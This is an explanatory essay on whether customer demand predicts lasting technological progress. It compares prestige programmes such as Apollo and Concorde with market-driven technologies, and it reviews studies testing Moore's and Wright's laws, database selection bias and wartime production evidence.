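# Does strong commercial demand predict sustained technological progress?

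## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

Technologies differ in how fast they improve and in how long the improvement lasts. Computer chips have improved for more than half a century. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) cites an estimate that processor performance had risen about 400,000-fold since 1971. By contrast, nobody has set foot on the Moon since 1972, as Roots of Progress notes in a chapter on stagnation, and Concorde, the French-British airliner built to fly at twice the speed of sound, left service in 2003 without a successor.

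A popular explanation for why chips kept improving is that there were always customers who would pay for a faster or cheaper one, and their money financed the next round of research. The Moon landings and Concorde, by contrast, depended on governments that wanted to show what they could do. Economists call the general idea "demand pull" and have argued about it since the 1950s. Forecasters also often cite paying customers as the reason they expect a trend to continue. In a forum discussion, *The prospect of an AI winter*, a contributor cited ChatGPT's very fast early growth as a sign that demand would keep AI going.

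### The claim and its proponents

Blake Scholl makes the case most bluntly in a 2025 Big Think essay that calls both Apollo and Concorde mistakes. Scholl argues that governments specified each of them to outdo the Soviet Union, and that neither led to anything a company could sell at a profit and gradually improve. Earlier airliners such as the Douglas DC-3 and the Boeing 707 were built because each company saw a market. Scholl calls the approach that works "customer-driven iteration", but has an interest in this conclusion as the head of Boom Supersonic, which hopes to sell supersonic airliners. Nobody can check the argument's boldest claim, that if a small supersonic business jet had come first, its sales would have paid for larger and faster aircraft.

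Michael Turner drew a similar contrast in 2004, when the flight of a privately built spaceplane led enthusiasts to talk about a Moore's law for rockets, after Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In The Space Review's *“Permission to believe” in a Moore’s Law for space launch?*, Turner replied that chipmakers had buyers who wanted to do ever more things electronically, while launch companies had nothing comparable. But Turner also thought that the physics was easier for chips. A smaller transistor is faster, uses less power and makes the system more reliable, whereas a rocket engineer who gains in one respect usually loses in another. If chips had both keen buyers and easier physics, we cannot tell which of the two mattered by comparing chips with rockets.

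Three months later, in the same magazine, David Hoerr agreed that no mass market had pushed launch costs down (*A “Moore’s Law” for space transportation*, 2004). But Hoerr doubted that physics was the obstacle, citing a 1967 paper by Max Hunter that found no fundamental reason why 1960s technology could not reach orbit for a few dollars a pound. Hoerr also argued that someone has to supply cheap spacecraft before demand can appear, just as people bought aeroplanes before they had a profitable use for them and found the uses by flying them. If that is right, a shortage of customers at the start is weak evidence about what will happen later.

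Most of these writers have a feedback loop in mind. As Thompson and Spanuth describe it, early adopters buy a product, their money pays for a better one, the better one attracts more buyers, and so on. Thompson and Spanuth add that for many products the loop winds down fairly soon, because further improvement becomes too difficult or the market stops growing.

The claim is that, among technologies that have already improved quickly for some years, those with *market pull* will more often than not go on improving for longer than those that depend on a *prestige programme*. Market pull means continuing purchases by customers who pay for the technology because it is useful to them. A prestige programme is a project that someone funds mainly to display national or personal achievement, with money that does not depend on sales. Because the claim is about odds, a single example, such as Concorde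 or a popular product that stalled, cannot prove or refute it.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski pointed out in the Idle Words talk *Web Design* (2014) that airlines kept buying jets even though the jets stopped getting faster. He argued that this was partly because speed became expensive and partly because existing aircraft were good enough, since very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. Sales therefore sustain the loop only if customers pay extra for improvement on the measure in question. Charles Rosenbauer (2026), in *Post-Scarcity Leads to Technological Stagnation*, applies the same reasoning to chips and predicts that Moore's law will stop if people cannot think of enough uses for the computing power they already have.

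An older, academic version of the claim comes from the economist Jacob Schmookler, who reasoned that the ability to invent is widespread and responds to profit, so a larger market will attract more invention. According to the short history in Basnet and Magee's *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), opinion later moved towards science as the driver and then towards a view that gives weight to both. Schmookler counted patents, and so did Scherer, who retested his work in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982) by classifying more than 15,000 patents from 443 American corporations. Patents track inventive activity, but a field can produce many patents while its performance improves slowly, so even a perfect match between sales and patents would not show how long the improvement lasts.

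### Fast, lasting and predictable

People who say that a technology "kept progressing" may mean any of three things, and it is easy to slide between them.

The *improvement rate* is the yearly percentage change in a technology's cost or performance. Researchers usually model it as exponential growth. *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* (2016) gives the standard form:

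q = q₀ · exp(k(t − t₀))

Here q is performance in year t, q₀ is performance in the starting year t₀, and k determines how fast performance improves. If performance per dollar improves by 48% a year (k is about 0.39), it rises fiftyfold in a decade, while at 8% a year it roughly doubles.

*Persistence* is how long a technology keeps improving at about the same rate. Suppose one technology improves by 40% a year for eight years and then stops improving, while another improves by 7% a year for forty years. Both end up about fifteen times better than they began, but the second is much more persistent. Apollo's admirers tend to point to the rate of improvement and its critics to the persistence, which is one reason they fail to address each other's arguments.

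*Predictability* is a separate outcome. Suppose another technology also becomes fifteen times better over forty years, but in a handful of jumps at irregular dates. Its progress lasts, but nobody could have used the first twenty years to predict how good it would be in year thirty. The usual test of predictability is a *hindcast*, a forecast made using only the data available at some earlier date and then scored against what happened. A stall can also be predictable if engineers know where the physical limit lies. Commercial demand might plausibly affect any one of these outcomes without affecting the others, so evidence about one doesn't settle the rest.

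The result of a test also depends on how progress is measured. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) takes the long-run rate from record-breaking performance across a whole field and ignores the ups and downs of single products or companies. Otherwise, the end of the propeller airliner would look like the end of progress in aviation. Some measures would also make a test of demand circular. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, by an author at the research group Epoch AI, extrapolates revenue growth to judge when AI might be able to do all remote work. That may be a sensible way to forecast, but revenue is itself a measure of demand, so it can't also serve as the measure of progress that demand is supposed to predict.

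### Who pays

Neil deGrasse Tyson wrote in Natural History (2006) that a clever idea needs someone to fund it, and that funders can lose interest. Different funders lose interest for different reasons, so it helps to consider them separately.

Private customers stop paying for better versions when the one they have is good enough, or when the next one costs more than it is worth to them. Military and other state buyers also want something that works and will often pay more than any household would, but their orders rise and fall with threats and budgets. Science agencies buy telescopes and particle accelerators to answer questions. Nobody expects a profit from the answers, so funding lasts as long as governments think the next question is worth the money. Prestige programmes tend to end once someone has reached the goal first, because there is then little reason to repeat the effort.

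Scholl credits governments when they act as demanding customers, citing production in the Second World War and the American military's early funding of the internet. Scholl objects to governments dictating the design of civil projects without regard to who will buy the result, not to public money itself. A test of the argument would therefore need to separate these two roles of government, not just compare public with private technologies.

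Real cases rarely stay in one category. ENIAC, the American computer of 1946, mainly calculated artillery tables. Thompson and Spanuth write that the market for general-purpose processors began with a few high-value uses in fields such as the military and space. So the best-known example of market pull began with non-commercial buyers. Concorde is also mixed, since governments paid to develop it and passengers then bought tickets for 27 years.

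Private investors also make market pull harder to identify, because they may pay for a technology well before customers do. The economist Tyler Cowen has observed that most of the major AI companies were spending billions while counting on revenue that had yet to arrive. Rosenbauer, more harshly, describes plans for trillion-dollar chip factories as production far ahead of any order. By the definition above, such investment is not market pull, or not yet, because investors are betting that customers will come. It is cleanest to record actual purchases, with their dates, and to treat investment as a forecast of demand.

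### S-curves, plateaus and reference classes

No technology can improve exponentially for ever. Many follow an *S-curve*, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens towards a limit. The early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth. Suppose two machines both start with a performance of 1 and at first double it every year, but one has no limit while the other follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

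| Year | No limit | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

In year 5 the two machines differ by about 3%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 15 one is more than thirty times better than the other. Between years 15 and 20 the limited machine gains only 3%, and an observer would say it has reached a *plateau*, a period of years in which a performance measure stops improving.

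A plateau can be temporary. If someone invents a new design with a higher ceiling, progress resumes, and the field's overall record becomes a chain of S-curves. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), interprets the history of the airspeed record this way, with jets replacing propellers and each type of engine reaching its own limit. A plateau alone also doesn't show why progress stopped. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), which identifies plateaus by eye and without a statistical test, lists physical limits, exhausted designs, regulation and shifts of research effort among the possible reasons. It also lists falling fuel prices, which would give farmers less reason to want an efficient tractor and are the only one of these causes clearly related to customer demand.

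An observer in year 5 who doesn't know the ceiling could follow Alexander's advice, which is to understand the process if possible and otherwise to assume that a trend will last, on average, about as long again as it already has, or another five years here. The alternative is to look at a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate what a new case will do. If the observer found 20 older technologies that had also doubled every year for five years, and 12 of them were still doubling in year 10, that would suggest a 60% chance. The observer could then split the list by market pull, and might find that 6 of the 8 technologies with it kept doubling (75%), compared with 6 of the 12 without it (50%). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the claim about demand, which is that forecasters should split the list this way and that AI, or whichever new technology is being forecast,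 belongs in the group with customers.

### The test one would want

Such an exercise can also mislead if the list leaves out failures. Suppose that whoever compiled the invented list forgot ten products that sold well for five years and then stalled. Including them lowers the success rate with market pull from 6 in 8 to 6 in 18, or 33%, so having customers now looks like a disadvantage. A fair test therefore needs many technologies, including the failures, from a list that somebody drew up without knowing how each one turned out.

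It also needs a narrow definition of demand. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed studies that had concluded that demand governs innovation, and found that most of them defined "demand factors" so broadly that the term included other kinds of influence. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, some of the studies had also selected their cases by outcome, and Mowery and Rosenberg thought demand was necessary but not sufficient for innovation. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, still judged the research inconclusive.

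The researchers should then code each technology's demand as it stood at the start, before anyone knew the outcome, because improvement itself can create demand. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) sets out to test whether products from faster-improving fields spread faster. If they do, sales measured after thirty years will show strong demand for whatever improved. Knowing the outcome can also bias the coding. A careful coder in 1969 might well have filed supersonic travel under market pull, though Scholl writes in hindsight that Concorde's economics never made sense. Pan Am was advertising Concorde alongside the Boeing 747 that year, and Cegłowski recounts that Boeing's top engineers had got themselves assigned to the company's own supersonic airliner and left the 747, supposedly a stopgap, to the B team.

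Even a test that did all this would show only that demand *predicts* persistence. That is enough for some forecasts, but saying what would happen if demand disappeared requires knowing whether demand causes the improvement. Turner's concern about physics matters here, because customers may simply choose whichever technologies are easiest to improve. Researchers could try to compare technologies with similar room for improvement, though that is hard to judge in advance. A better approach is to study *exogenous demand*, which changes for reasons unrelated to the technology's own cost, as when a war suddenly requires thousands of aircraft.

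Nobody seems to have published a study that codes many technologies by type of demand and then tracks how long each one kept improving. The closest available evidence has gaps. Large collections of cost and production histories cover many technologies but do not record why people bought them. Wars and subsidies change demand abruptly, but only for a few products and usually for a few years. Programme histories describe in detail who paid and why they stopped, but historians chose those cases because they already knew the outcome.

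## Does production forecast falling costs better than the calendar does?

If paying customers keep a technology improving, knowing how many units manufacturers will have made by a future date should give a better forecast of its cost than knowing only the date. Researchers can test this because some cost datasets record how much of a product manufacturers made each year, which is a rough measure of demand.

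### Three formulas for falling costs

The *generalised Moore's law* is the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time:

y = B · exp(−mt)

Here y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time in years, B is the starting cost and m is the rate at which cost falls. If m is 0.10, cost falls by about 10% a year, however many units people buy.

*Wright's law*, or the experience curve, is the hypothesis that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, which means everything that manufacturers have made so far:

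y = B · x^(−w)

Now x is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit and w sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so an exponent of 0.32 cuts cost by about 20%. Theodore Wright proposed the law in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. The usual explanation is learning by doing, which means that people get better at making something as they make more of it.

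In 1982 Goddard argued that the scale of production matters instead, because a large factory can make each unit more cheaply than a small one:

y = B · q^(−s)

In this formula q is annual production and s is another exponent. To see how the three differ, suppose annual sales suddenly halve. Goddard's formula predicts that cost will go back up, because manufacturers lose economies of scale. Wright's law predicts that cost will keep falling but more slowly, because people keep what they have learned and add to it at a lower rate. Moore's law predicts that cost will keep falling at the same rate as before.

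### A contest on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, made the first statistically rigorous comparison of these formulas. They used 62 series of cost and production data, each covering 10 to 39 years, from the Santa Fe Institute's *Performance Curve Database*. MIT News reported that the products ranged from aluminium and beer to computers and solar cells.

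They scored the formulas with hindcasts. For every technology and every possible starting year, they fitted each formula to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year, which gave them 37,745 errors. They measured the errors on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as much as a forecast of half of it.

Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but Moore's law came very close. The errors from Moore's law grew slightly faster as the forecasts reached further ahead, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula did worse than the others over short periods, which suggests that cumulative production contains some information that a single year's output lacks. But it wasn't much worse, so economies of scale may account for a good part of what looks like learning. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies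 as between formulas.

All the formulas became less accurate the further ahead they forecast. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 a year. If it starts at 0.17, it reaches 0.42 after ten years, which means an error of 0.18. The error is measured in base-ten logarithms, so the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 10^0.18, or about 1.5. After twenty years the factor is about 2.8. For comparison, a product whose cost falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year becomes about 2.7 times cheaper in ten years and more than seven times cheaper in twenty, so such forecasts are rough but still useful.

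The comparison also favored Wright's law because its cost forecasts used actual figures for cumulative production. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, and any mistake there would add to the error. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time alone.

Nagy and colleagues tested a formula, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, that uses both time and production to predict costs. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from the final comparison. Time and production usually rise together, which makes it very hard to tell how much of the fall in cost is due to each.

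### Why the two laws nearly tie

Sahal had worked out the reason in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g:

x = A · exp(gt)

Solving this for time gives t = ln(x/A)/g. We can then put that expression in place of t in Moore's law:

y = B · exp(−m · ln(x/A)/g) = B · (x/A)^(−m/g)

Since A and B are constants, this is Wright's law with an exponent of w = m/g. So if costs fall exponentially while production grows exponentially, plotting one against the other will produce an experience curve even if production has no effect on cost.

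If a product's cost falls at a rate of m = 0.10 a year while its cumulative production grows at g = 0.20, Wright's exponent is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. Each doubling of production then multiplies cost by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, a cut of 29%. Production doubles about every three and a half years, over which Moore's law also predicts a cut of 29%. As long as both trends continue, no amount of data can show which law is right.

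Suppose that customers lose interest and the growth of production halves to 0.10. Wright's law predicts that cost will fall at 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, or about 5% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10%. The Wright forecast takes some years to settle at 5% because growth in cumulative production slows gradually. The table shows what each law predicts ten years after several such changes, with cost set to 100 at the time of the change.

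| Annual production after the change | Cost under Wright's law | Cost under Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| Growth doubles to 0.40 | 19 | 37 |
| Growth stays at 0.20 | 37 | 37 |
| Growth halves to 0.10 | 47 | 37 |
| Production stays level | 58 | 37 |
| Production stops | 100 | 37 |

Researchers can tell the two laws apart only when demand breaks from its trend, and even a fairly serious break may not be enough. If growth halves, the forecasts after ten years are 47 and 37. These differ by a factor of 1.3, but a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.5. Researchers would therefore need many products with slowing sales, or a much sharper change. The difference between the forecasts is largest when production stops, but then there is usually no new price to record.

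Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology they studied. They acknowledged that their database had too few exceptions to tell the two laws apart.

### Looking for breaks in the data

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison with 51 technologies, mostly from the same database. They related each year's change in cost to that year's growth in cumulative production, whereas Nagy and colleagues had related the levels of the two. Using levels can mislead, because two quantities that both follow a trend will look related even if they aren't. Lafond and colleagues found warning signs of this problem in about half the cases, but acknowledged that their own method did not fully solve it.

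The result was another near tie, even though Wright's law again had the actual production figures in advance. When one law's cost forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. Wright's law looked slightly better at the longest horizons, but few of the series were long enough to test that. If solar panel production kept growing at its past rate, both laws implied that cost would fall at a rate of 0.121 a year.

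They also confirmed Sahal's result by measuring the three rates separately. A few of their figures show how well it works:

| Technology | Rate of fall in cost (m) | Growth of cumulative production (g) | m/g | Measured Wright exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Beer | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Polystyrene | 0.061 | 0.214 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
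| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The match is poorer for polystyrene and wind turbines, whose production grew much less steadily than that of beer. Irregular cases like these could show which law fits better. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the growth of cumulative production varied a lot from year to year for nine technologies (a standard deviation above 0.12). Wright's law leaves less of the change in cost unexplained for five of them: transistors, memory chips, solar panels, magnesium and titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal. Moore's law does better for hard disks, laser diodes, polystyrene and wind turbines. Most of the differences are small. The largest in absolute terms is for hard disks, where Moore's law fits better, and the largest in proportion is for titanium sponge, where Wright's law does. Nine products are too few to decide anything, and fitting past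 data is easier than forecasting, but there is no sign here that production becomes a much better guide when demand is unsteady.

There are so few useful cases partly because cumulative production, the variable Wright's law uses, smooths out booms and slumps. A bad year can sharply reduce that year's output but leaves a total built up over decades only slightly lower than it would have been. For aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.256 for production but only 0.040 for cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues derived a general formula for this effect. If production grows by 10% a year on average, with typical swings of 10 percentage points, growth in cumulative production swings by only about 2 points.

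The agreement between these studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Doyne Farmer is an author of both and they share most of their data. Lafond and colleagues mention one earlier test, by Alberth in 2008, in which experience curves performed far better than a time trend. Alberth measured the forecast horizon in doublings of production instead of years, which may partly explain the different result.

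### What production figures can say about demand

Even if Wright's law clearly forecast costs better than the calendar does, that would not show whether sales reduce costs or low costs increase sales. Suppose university research alone causes the 10% annual fall in cost in the earlier example, and customers buy about 2% more for every 1% fall in price. Production will then grow by about 20% a year, and costs will follow a perfect experience curve with an exponent of 0.5, even though the customers contributed nothing to the improvement. Lafond and colleagues mention this possibility and stress that the correlation between production and cost is well established but a causal relationship is not. Evidence about cause has to come from demand that changed for reasons unrelated to cost, such as orders for weapons in the Second World War.

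If production does matter, learning on the factory floor need not be the reason. Lafond and colleagues cite Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), who studied a large chemical producer and argued that past production led the company to expect more production in future, which gave it a reason to spend on research. That explanation is much closer than learning by doing to the feedback loop that Scholl and others describe. It also implies that expected sales matter more than past sales, and none of the three formulas includes expectations.

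Production is also different from market pull, because the figures count a unit the same way whether a household, an army or a subsidised power company bought it. Solar cells, for example, had their first practical use on the American satellite Vanguard I in 1958. If Wright's law is correct, a government could reduce costs as much as a market does by ordering the same number of units. So the law supports only part of the popular explanation. It gives a reason to expect progress to slow when orders dwindle, but no reason to think that commercial orders are better than others, except that they may last longer.

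Recent data on wind power also show that growing production does not reduce every cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, split the cost of building solar and wind farms into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. The costs of solar panels and the other costs of solar farms both fell by about 12% a year. Wind turbines became about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of wind farms did not fall at all over almost three decades, even though the same customers were paying for both and the world's wind capacity was growing roughly exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that this may be because turbines became cheaper partly by becoming bigger, which also made them harder to install.

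### Patents as a measure of effort

Production is only one way to measure how much effort goes into a technology. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) studied performance in 28 fields, using the number of patents as their main measure of effort. For each field, they used r², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, to measure how closely performance followed time and how closely it followed patents. An r² of 1 means a perfect fit.

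Performance tracked time more closely than it tracked patents. All 28 fields had an r² above 0.7 when performance was plotted against time, but nine had an r² below 0.5 when it was plotted against patents. An earlier version of the work by Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) explains part of the difference. In some fields, the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Sahal's relationship worked poorly there, but performance still improved exponentially, consistent with Moore's law. The production data lack such breaks from exponential growth.

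In a doctoral thesis on the same 28 fields, *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*, Benson found no correlation between the number of patents in a field and its improvement rate. The rates ranged from about 3.4% a year for battery energy stored per kilogram to about 36% for computer chips. The improvement rate did correlate (0.74) with how often other patents cited a field's patents in the first three years after publication. Whatever makes a field's inventions quickly useful to other inventors therefore seems to matter more than the number of inventions.

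These results count against the idea that more effort always brings faster progress, but they are little help in judging the role of customers, because patents are evidence of invention rather than sales. Magee and colleagues analysed production and revenue for only one field, integrated circuits, and found that Sahal's relationship held for both. A good fit proves little, because performance will follow a power law of production, revenue, patents or anything else that grew exponentially over the same decades. A high r² against time is also easy to get for any measure that rises fairly steadily, and it is a weaker test than a hindcast.

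*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* concludes in its published summary that when designs change, Wright's law "appears to be a shadow of Moore's Law". It suggests that experience curves may be more relevant to a single design in a single factory. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* similarly says that Moore compared successive designs, while Wright's approach originally followed the production of one. This distinction seems sensible, because a factory that makes thousands of identical aeroplanes has plenty of chances to learn, but the step from propellers to jets needs a new idea, which building more propeller aircraft may not supply.

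Nagy and colleagues, by contrast, expected production to forecast better than time over long periods. They noted that information technology had improved faster than exponentially over many decades. Moore's law with a constant rate can't reproduce that, but Wright's law can if production also accelerates. Nagy and colleagues measured unit costs, while Magee and colleagues measured technical performance across designs. Both groups had few cases in which production didn't grow at a steady rate, so neither could show that the other was wrong.

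According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, the question is still open, but solar power may soon provide a good test. If solar and wind power kept growing at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Solar electricity in 2050 would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower growth. This gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts, so a single technology may again not be enough to settle the question.

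### Which technologies get into the database

For comparing market pull with prestige, the greatest weakness of this evidence is the choice of technologies. Nagy and colleagues included every series they could find that met their conditions. Among other conditions, a series needed at least ten years of both cost and production data with no missing years, and its unit had to keep the same function throughout so that prices were comparable from year to year.

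Those conditions are reasonable for comparing formulas, but they exclude almost every abandoned prestige project. Astronauts landed on the Moon in only three calendar years, 1969, 1971 and 1972, so the landings could not have produced a ten-year series. A longer programme might still not qualify if it built only a few machines or changed their purpose each time. The conditions also exclude commercial products that failed within a few years. The database therefore contains hardly any failures of either kind, and nobody can use it to calculate whether technologies with customers fail less often.

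Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, made a rare comparison of the two laws in space exploration, which states have mostly paid for. Exploration spacecraft have no market price, so they measured progress by how long each craft kept working. Lifespans doubled about every seven years, or grew about sixfold with each doubling of the number of craft. The two laws fitted almost equally well, with an average error of 2.485 for Moore's and 2.459 for Wright's. So the laws can also perform almost equally well where there are few commercial buyers.

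But their measure has a serious flaw. To include recent missions fairly, they dated each craft by the year it stopped working. The earliest craft in the data flew in 1959, so one that stopped in 1965 could not have lasted more than about six years, however well engineers built it. Some of the upward trend therefore comes from the dating method. The data also suggest that improvement slowed in the 1990s. Among NASA missions that ended after 1990, lifespans doubled only about every 17 years.

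The commercial part of the database also has gaps. Farmer and Lafond (2015) used it in *How predictable is technological progress?* to work out error bands for cost forecasts, and they say that they and their predecessors collected the data mainly according to availability. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) lists the sources, which include published studies, market reports and personal communications. Many of the studies were about experience curves, and researchers are more likely to publish an experience curve for a product whose cost has fallen. Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample is probably strongly biased for this reason. They also kept only technologies whose production was growing, which removed the declines in demand that would have been most useful.

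Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and left out 13 because the data did not show a statistically significant improvement. These included petrol, crude oil, maize, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost had gone up, and people went on buying most of the 13 in large quantities. Some of the 13 series were only about ten years long, so the test may have missed slow progress. Still, about a fifth of a collection made up almost entirely of things people buy showed no clear improvement, and a reader who sees only the other 53 will overestimate how much customer demand can improve technology.

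The database is also a poor guide to how long cost declines last. Many of its series are for industrial chemicals and end around 1972, because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published that year. They don't show whether costs kept falling for decades afterward or soon levelled off.

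## Does extra demand cause faster improvement?

Lower prices attract buyers, so a product's sales can grow as its cost falls even if the sales didn't lower the cost. Economists call this *reverse causality*. To avoid it, researchers look for exogenous demand, which changes for reasons unrelated to the product's cost, such as a war or a baby boom.

### How misleading can the correlation be?

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain the problem with a model that William Nordhaus published in 2014. Suppose that cost depends on experience, measured as cumulative production, and also on outside progress that would happen anyway:

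c = c₀ · Z^(−b) · exp(−at)

Here c is the cost of one unit, Z is cumulative production, b is the true effect of experience and a is the rate at which outside progress lowers cost. Annual sales, Q, depend in turn on cost:

Q = D₀ · c^(−ε) · exp(dt)

If price equals cost, ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and d is the rate at which demand grows for other reasons, such as a growing population. When production grows exponentially, the two equations together imply a growth rate of

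g = (aε + d)/(1 − bε)

while cost falls at a rate of a + bg. An analyst who credits experience with the whole fall will measure an exponent of (a + bg)/g, which is b + a/g instead of b.

The error can be large. Suppose that each doubling of experience actually cuts cost by only 7% (b = 0.1), while outside progress cuts it by 5% a year. Sales rise by 2% for every 1% fall in price, and demand would grow by 2% a year even if prices stayed the same. Production then grows by 15% a year and cost falls by 6.5%. The analyst will measure an exponent of 0.065/0.15, or 0.43, and conclude that each doubling cuts cost by 26%. A government that relied on that figure and paid for a doubling would get only about a quarter of the saving it expected from the extra production.

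If buyers ignore the price, ε is zero and lower costs no longer raise sales. But unless production also departs from steady growth, outside progress will still look like the effect of experience.

### American arms production in the Second World War

American orders for weapons in the Second World War came close to meeting both conditions. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and what the armed forces ordered depended mainly on the fighting. In 1940 contracting officials used twelve criteria, including price. By March 1942 they used only three: speed of delivery, saving the best factories for the most difficult products, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A War Department review board said in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders later levelled off and fell, so production, experience and time did not all rise together.

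Demand was not completely independent of cost. A firm that performed well could hope for more orders, and the government may have preferred the cheaper of two similar aircraft. Lafond and colleagues argue that this mattered little, because most factories were working near full capacity and an army can't replace its tanks with bombers just because bombers have become cheaper.

Ford's M-20 armoured car shows how changes in orders help distinguish Wright's law from Goddard's formula. Ford began making the car in May 1943, and output peaked at about 400 a month that September. By spring 1944 output had dropped sharply, and it never returned to the peak. The labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously and closely followed cumulative production, as Wright's law predicts. Under Goddard's formula, it should have risen again when output dropped.

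One vehicle is little evidence, so Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The most detailed has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit: 124 for aircraft, 5 for ships and 23 from Ford's archives, mostly for vehicles. Another covers 523 military products of all kinds, using a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The handbook gives only two costs for each product, one from early in the war and one from late in the war. The third dataset consists of ten indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches.

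For each dataset, they estimated how much of the fall in cost went with growing experience of making that product and how much happened over time regardless, which they call the time trend. The cuts per doubling in the table follow from their estimated exponents.

| Data | Average monthly fall | Cut from doubling experience | Time trend's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
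| Cost per unit | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Together, the three datasets suggest that experience and the time trend contributed about equally to improvement. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, also finds that their contributions were roughly similar. These results are better evidence that demand can cause improvement than peacetime experience curves are, but they also imply that about half of the improvement did not come from making more of the product.

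The evidence for an effect of experience is strongest in the data on labour hours, but these are the least complete measure of cost. A factory can save labour by buying machines, so its hours per unit may fall much faster than its total costs. Lafond and colleagues cite Peter Thompson's 2001 study of the Liberty ships, cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the war. With better data on the yards' equipment, Thompson concluded that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning by doing and that most of the gain came from extra capital. The contract prices avoid this problem, but there are few price series. The estimated effect of experience on these prices disappears if each branch is allowed its own time trend, although the margin of error is then too wide to rule out the original estimate.

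Improvement also varied widely between products. The Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods, paid higher prices as its total purchases grew. Manufacturers had been making these goods in large quantities long before the war, so they may have had less left to learn. In shipbuilding, the speed of improvement varied more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that management mattered. Lafond and colleagues therefore advise governments to check that a product's cost has fallen with experience before buying more of it to lower its cost.

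Demand may also have contributed to the time trend. The trend includes anything that lowered costs across many products, which in a war economy could include research or management skills that other military orders had paid for. Lafond and colleagues tested for this by adding total war production to their estimates and found no consistent effect. But they had no monthly figures for research on each product, so they could not say why experience or the passage of time lowered costs.

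### Practice or pressure?

The cost of Boeing's B-17 bomber followed a different pattern from the M-20's. *Learning by New Experiences* (Mishina, 1999) studies the main B-17 factory in Seattle, where each airframe took 142,837 hours of direct labour in September 1941 and only 15,316 in August 1944. Production had peaked in March 1944, at 362 aircraft in a month, and Boeing had begun converting the factory to build the newer B-29. In December the factory delivered only 100 B-17s, and each took 21,357 hours. Cumulative production can't fall, so it can't explain this rise in labour hours.

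Mishina also doubts that practice on the factory floor explains the earlier fall. Many of the skilled men who had built the first B-17s enlisted or became supervisors. Boeing replaced them with anyone it could find, and the newcomers often left within a year or two. The number of women at the plant rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944, so a largely inexperienced workforce achieved the best results. New buildings and equipment don't explain the fall either, because Boeing had most of them in place by the middle of 1942.

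Mishina credits the way managers organised production. They had equipped the factory to make 75 aircraft a month, so the only way to make four times as many in the same space was to move each one through the building faster. They divided the work into smaller sections so more people could work on an aircraft at once. They controlled the flow of parts more tightly and reduced the mistakes that left assembly workers with parts that did not fit. The average time an aircraft spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944.

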